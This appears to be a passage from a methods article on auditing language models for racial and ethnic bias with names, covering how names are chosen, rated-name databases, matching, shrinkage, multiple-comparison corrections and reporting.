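Other researchers pick the most distinctive names, although most Black children in Gaddis's records did not have one. Such a list exaggerates how strongly most people's names signal race. Gautam and colleagues warn that dropping uninformative names causes selection bias. An auditor could instead draw people at random from a register and use their names, so that a name with twice as many bearers is twice as likely to be drawn. The list would then include names that both groups use, such as Anthony and Joshua.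 The measured gap would probably shrink, but it would better describe the average member of the group.

A third habit is to reuse the names from older résumé studies. Bertrand and Mullainathan's names come from people born between 1974 and 1979, who are now about 50, as do the names that Kline and colleagues added. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), a test of hiring, lending and medical decisions, still uses such names. Its 30 names include Jill, Greg, Lakisha and Tyrone.

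The age a name suggests could affect a model's answers even if the prompt doesn't mention age. Johfre tested 228 American names and found that most of them strongly signal age, and that people are much more likely to read older-sounding names as white than as Black. A difference between a model's answers for white and Black names may therefore be partly due to apparent age. Birth records are a poor way to correct for this, because the age people guessed from a name often didn't match the average birth year of people with that name.

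Reused names also suggest a social class. Morla and colleagues asked ten volunteers to rate their 30 names. The volunteers recognised the intended race every time, but they gave Black names a lower social status in 56% of ratings and never did so for white names. In 95% of ratings of Hispanic names, they assumed the person was foreign-born. Ten people recruited by the researchers are not a representative sample, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. One language model given the same task exaggerated the class difference, giving Black names a lower social status in 93% of ratings.

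### Databases of rated names

Auditors can look up many of these associations before they choose names. In *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, Elder and Hayes (2023) published ratings of perceived race for 1,000 common American first names and 21 surnames, and of 26 social and personal characteristics for 336 first names. The ratings of these characteristics varied widely even among names of the same race and gender, so two names that stand for the same group in an audit can suggest quite different people.

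Another American database from 2023 covers full names. In three surveys, 4,026 people made more than 44,000 judgements of 600 names, or about 74 per name. They guessed each person's race, education, income and citizenship. Raters disagreed about even the clearest names: 93% thought Thomas Wagner was white, 91% thought Wei Li was Asian and 89% thought Lakisha Jackson was Black. Raters recognised names from their own group 85% of the time and names from other groups 71% of the time. The 600 names combine at most 60 first names with various surnames, so an audit that used them all would test no more than 60 first names.

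For Germany, *Perceived Biological and Social Characteristics of a Representative Set* provides ratings of 2,000 first names, including how familiar and how foreign they seem.

These databases describe what people infer, and a model may infer something else. GPT-5.2, for example, seldom recognised Elder and Hayes's Black names as Black when Tonneau and colleagues tested it. An auditor should therefore also ask the model the raters' questions, in separate conversations so that they can't influence its answers in the audit.

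### Whether to match names

An auditor who finds a gap between Black and white names can test whether frequency, length, distinctiveness or token count explains it by matching names. The auditor pairs each Black name with a white name that is about as frequent, as long and as distinctive of its own group, and that the model splits into the same number of tokens. The auditor then drops any name without a close match. Nayeem and Rafiei used a similar procedure within groups to study token count.

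Matching can hide a gap between groups if these features differ between the groups in real life. Suppose a model gives applicants with single-token names a score of 70 and applicants with split names a score of 66, whatever their race. Suppose also that half of white applicants have a single-token name, but only a fifth of Black applicants do. The average score is then 68 for white applicants and 66.8 for Black applicants. A matched audit would find no gap, although Black applicants score 1.2 points lower on average.

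People who favour matching want to know what causes a gap. In this example, the matched result correctly shows that the model reacts to the split and not to race, so a developer would know where to look for a fix. Elder and Hayes similarly recommend choosing names that signal race and gender with as few other associations as possible.

The opposing view is that an audit should measure how a model treats people with the names they actually have. Black applicants can't exchange their names for ones that match those of white applicants, and it makes no difference to a rejected applicant whether race or a tokenizer caused the rejection. Morla and colleagues lean toward this view, interpreting their results as a response to everything about a name and not to race alone.

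The unmatched comparison is the right one for deciding whether a model treats two groups equally, because it includes every way a name can affect the outcome. The matched comparison helps explain the result. Auditors with a long list of names can calculate both from the same answers. The difference between them (1.2 points in the example) estimates how much of the gap is associated with the matched features, but the real cause could still be something else that varies with those features, such as how often a name appears in training text.

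However, a matched list is a poor place to look for the worst-affected names. Very rare or distinctive names are the least likely to have a counterpart in another group, so matching tends to remove the names that might draw the most unusual answers.

### The name at the top of the list

If an audit tests 30 names from one group and the model treats them all alike, the highest measured rate will still be about two standard errors above the true rate. With 20 answers per name and a true rate of 10%, the top name will typically show about 25%, so an auditor who singled it out would be reporting chance variation.

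One safeguard is to flag a name only if it is at least 3.1 standard errors from the average, instead of the usual two, which keeps the chance of any false alarm among 30 names at 5%. This threshold is a difference of about 21 points with 20 answers per name, or 4.7 points with 400.

A threshold shows which names differ from the average but not by how much, and the names that pass it will tend to look worse than they are. Shrinkage corrects for this by moving each measured rate towards the group average:

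*adjusted rate = group average + w × (measured rate − group average)*

*w = s² / (s² + e²/R)*

As before, *s* is the true spread between names, *e* is the spread between answers to one name, and *R* is the number of answers per name. The weight *w* is the share of the variation in measured rates that comes from true differences between names. If *s* is 4 points and *e* is 30 points, *w* is 0.88 with 400 answers per name and 0.26 with 20.

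The next table applies these weights to the five names for which Pawar and colleagues published the share of answers that leaned towards China. The five shares average 11.9%.

| Name | Measured rate | Adjusted, if based on 400 answers | Adjusted, if based on 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 17.8% | 17.1% | 13.5% |
| Yu | 13.7% | 13.5% | 12.4% |
| Cherry | 10.9% | 11.0% | 11.7% |
| Jun | 10.1% | 10.3% | 11.4% |
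| Jason | 7.2% | 7.8% | 10.7% |
| Margin of error | | ±2.8 points | ±6.7 points |

With 400 answers per name, the figures barely change and Chen clearly differs from Jason. We could conclude almost nothing about any one name if the same measurements came from only 20 answers each. The true margins are somewhat wider, because five names give only rough estimates of the group average and *s*.

Shrinkage can also hide the names an auditor is looking for. The formula works best if the true rates follow a bell curve. Suppose instead that 95% of names have a rate of about 9% and the other 5% have a rate of 27%, which again makes *s* about 4 points. The adjusted rate for a badly affected name would then average only 14.5% with 20 answers per name, compared with 25% with 400.

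Kline and colleagues avoided the bell-curve assumption by estimating the shape of the distribution from their data. They still could not reliably rank the 76 first names in their résumé experiment, even with about 1,100 applications per name. Ranking every name separately would have put an expected 28% of pairs in the wrong order. When they required about 80% confidence before placing one name above another, the names formed only two grades, and the expected share of misordered pairs fell to 7%. The lower grade had 23 names, 20 of them Black, and the data could not identify the worst name among them.

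A model can answer far more often than an employer, so an auditor can retest the suspicious names. For example, an audit could start with 50 names and 40 answers each, then collect 400 new answers for each of the ten names with the highest rates. If one name had a true rate of 27% and the rest had 9%, it would make this shortlist about 97% of the time. The auditor should then estimate each shortlisted name's rate from the new answers alone, because luck in the first round helped decide which names were shortlisted. The two rounds take 6,000 answers, instead of the 20,000 needed to test all 50 names 400 times.

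### Spread grows with the number of groups

Chance also inflates the measured differences between groups. Suppose an auditor submits the same application under six names, one for each group, and subtracts the lowest score from the highest. To see how much of this spread is noise, the auditor submits one version twice and takes the difference between the two scores. Even if the model has no bias, the spread of six scores will on average be about 2.25 times the difference between two, because six scores are more likely to include an unusually high or low one.

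Morla and colleagues made this mistake in an earlier draft, where they found a ratio of about 2.4 and took it as evidence of substantial disparity. They now give factors for up to ten groups. The last row here extends the calculation to 30 names.

| Groups or names compared | Expected spread, relative to the difference between two scores |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.82 |
| 6 | 2.25 |
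| 10 | 2.73 |
| 30 | 3.62 |

These factors assume that the noise follows a bell curve. Morla and colleagues prefer to compare the spread of six scores with the spread expected from six identical requests, which doesn't require that assumption. In 40 combinations of model, task and prompt, the uncorrected ratio suggested disparity in 32 and the corrected ratio in 10. Most of those 10 are also doubtful, because the model repeated its answers almost exactly, leaving hardly any noise.

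A consistent difference between groups can be too small to widen the spread. To look for one, the researchers shuffled the group labels within each set of six and checked whether the real group averages differed more than the shuffled ones. Four of 34 tests were significant, all in hiring. In all four, white men's names had the lowest average, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest group. With five names per group, the researchers could not tell whether the group or those particular names caused the difference.

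Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, had already shown that several common measures of spread between groups are too high on average. For the variance, the auditor can correct this by subtracting the part due to noise, as in the earlier formula for *s²*. They also found that the bootstrap needs a larger correction. This popular method calculates a margin of error by drawing new samples from the data and repeating the analysis on each. Every new sample contains the original data's noise and adds more, so the auditor has to subtract the noise roughly twice.

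In a simulation of 100 groups with no true differences, the 95% intervals from bootstrapping the ordinary corrected estimate never included the true value, zero. With the double correction, 99.7% of the intervals included it. The ordinary correction would have the same problem with 100 names from one group.

### What a name can stand for

An audit that uses names tests only one way of signalling a group, however well the auditor chooses and analyses them. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, compared names with direct statements and earlier conversations. They sent seven models requests for advice, fact-checking, moral judgements and political writing, and collected 10.5 million answers. For each signal, they ran 24 tests of whether the answers differed by age, gender or race.

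Only one of the 24 tests found a significant difference when the signal was a name in the model's standing instructions. Nine did when the signal was earlier conversations written by real people, and 20 did when the user stated the attribute directly. On two of the tasks, the difference between Black and white users tended to reverse depending on whether the signal was a conversation or a direct statement.

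Weeber and colleagues suggest that models do not firmly connect a name to the group it is meant to signal, and that they may treat a direct statement of someone's group as a request for a tailored answer. A small gap between names is therefore weak evidence that a model would treat people equally if it knew their group. A large gap after a direct statement may overstate what happens in ordinary use, because people seldom state their race before asking a question. The researchers recommend testing several signals. They used only five names per group and compared only averages.

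Gautam and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a name is an unreliable guide to the person who has it. Andrea is usually a boy's name in Italy and a girl's name in Germany. In one study they cite, software that guessed race from names was wrong for 55% to 75% of people who identified as Filipino, Black, or Middle Eastern and North African, but for less than 10% of those who identified as white, Chinese or Korean.

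They consider it acceptable to study what a model associates with a name, and only marginally acceptable to let invented people stand for a group, as most audits do. They reject conclusions about real people's identities that rest on names alone. An audit of invented applicants measures the model's reaction to the name, so it doesn't depend on guessing anyone's identity correctly. But an auditor who wants to know how Black users fare in practice needs answers given to users who have stated their own race.

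### What to report

Because a result depends on the names, an audit report should print all of them, with surnames, and say how the researchers chose them, including which records and birth years they used. It should also show how often people and the tested model recognised the intended group. Morla and colleagues publish their full list and report how their results change when they leave out each name in turn. Dropping Allison Schroeder changed the average spread by 3.3 points in one hiring test, while dropping any single name changed it by at most 0.42 points in lending or medicine.

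Such a check identifies influential names but doesn't show how a model treats each one. For that, the report needs a row for every name with the number of answers, the measured rate, and the adjusted rate with its interval. Each row should also give the token count and how many people have the name, so that readers can weight the names by how common they are or match them differently.

A study should report the spread among names within a group alongside the gap between groups, each with its own interval. For the earlier example with 50 names per group and 40 answers per name, the main result could read: "The gap between the groups is 0.5 points (95% interval −2.0 to 3.0), and the standard deviation between names within a group is 4 points (2.7 to 5.4)."
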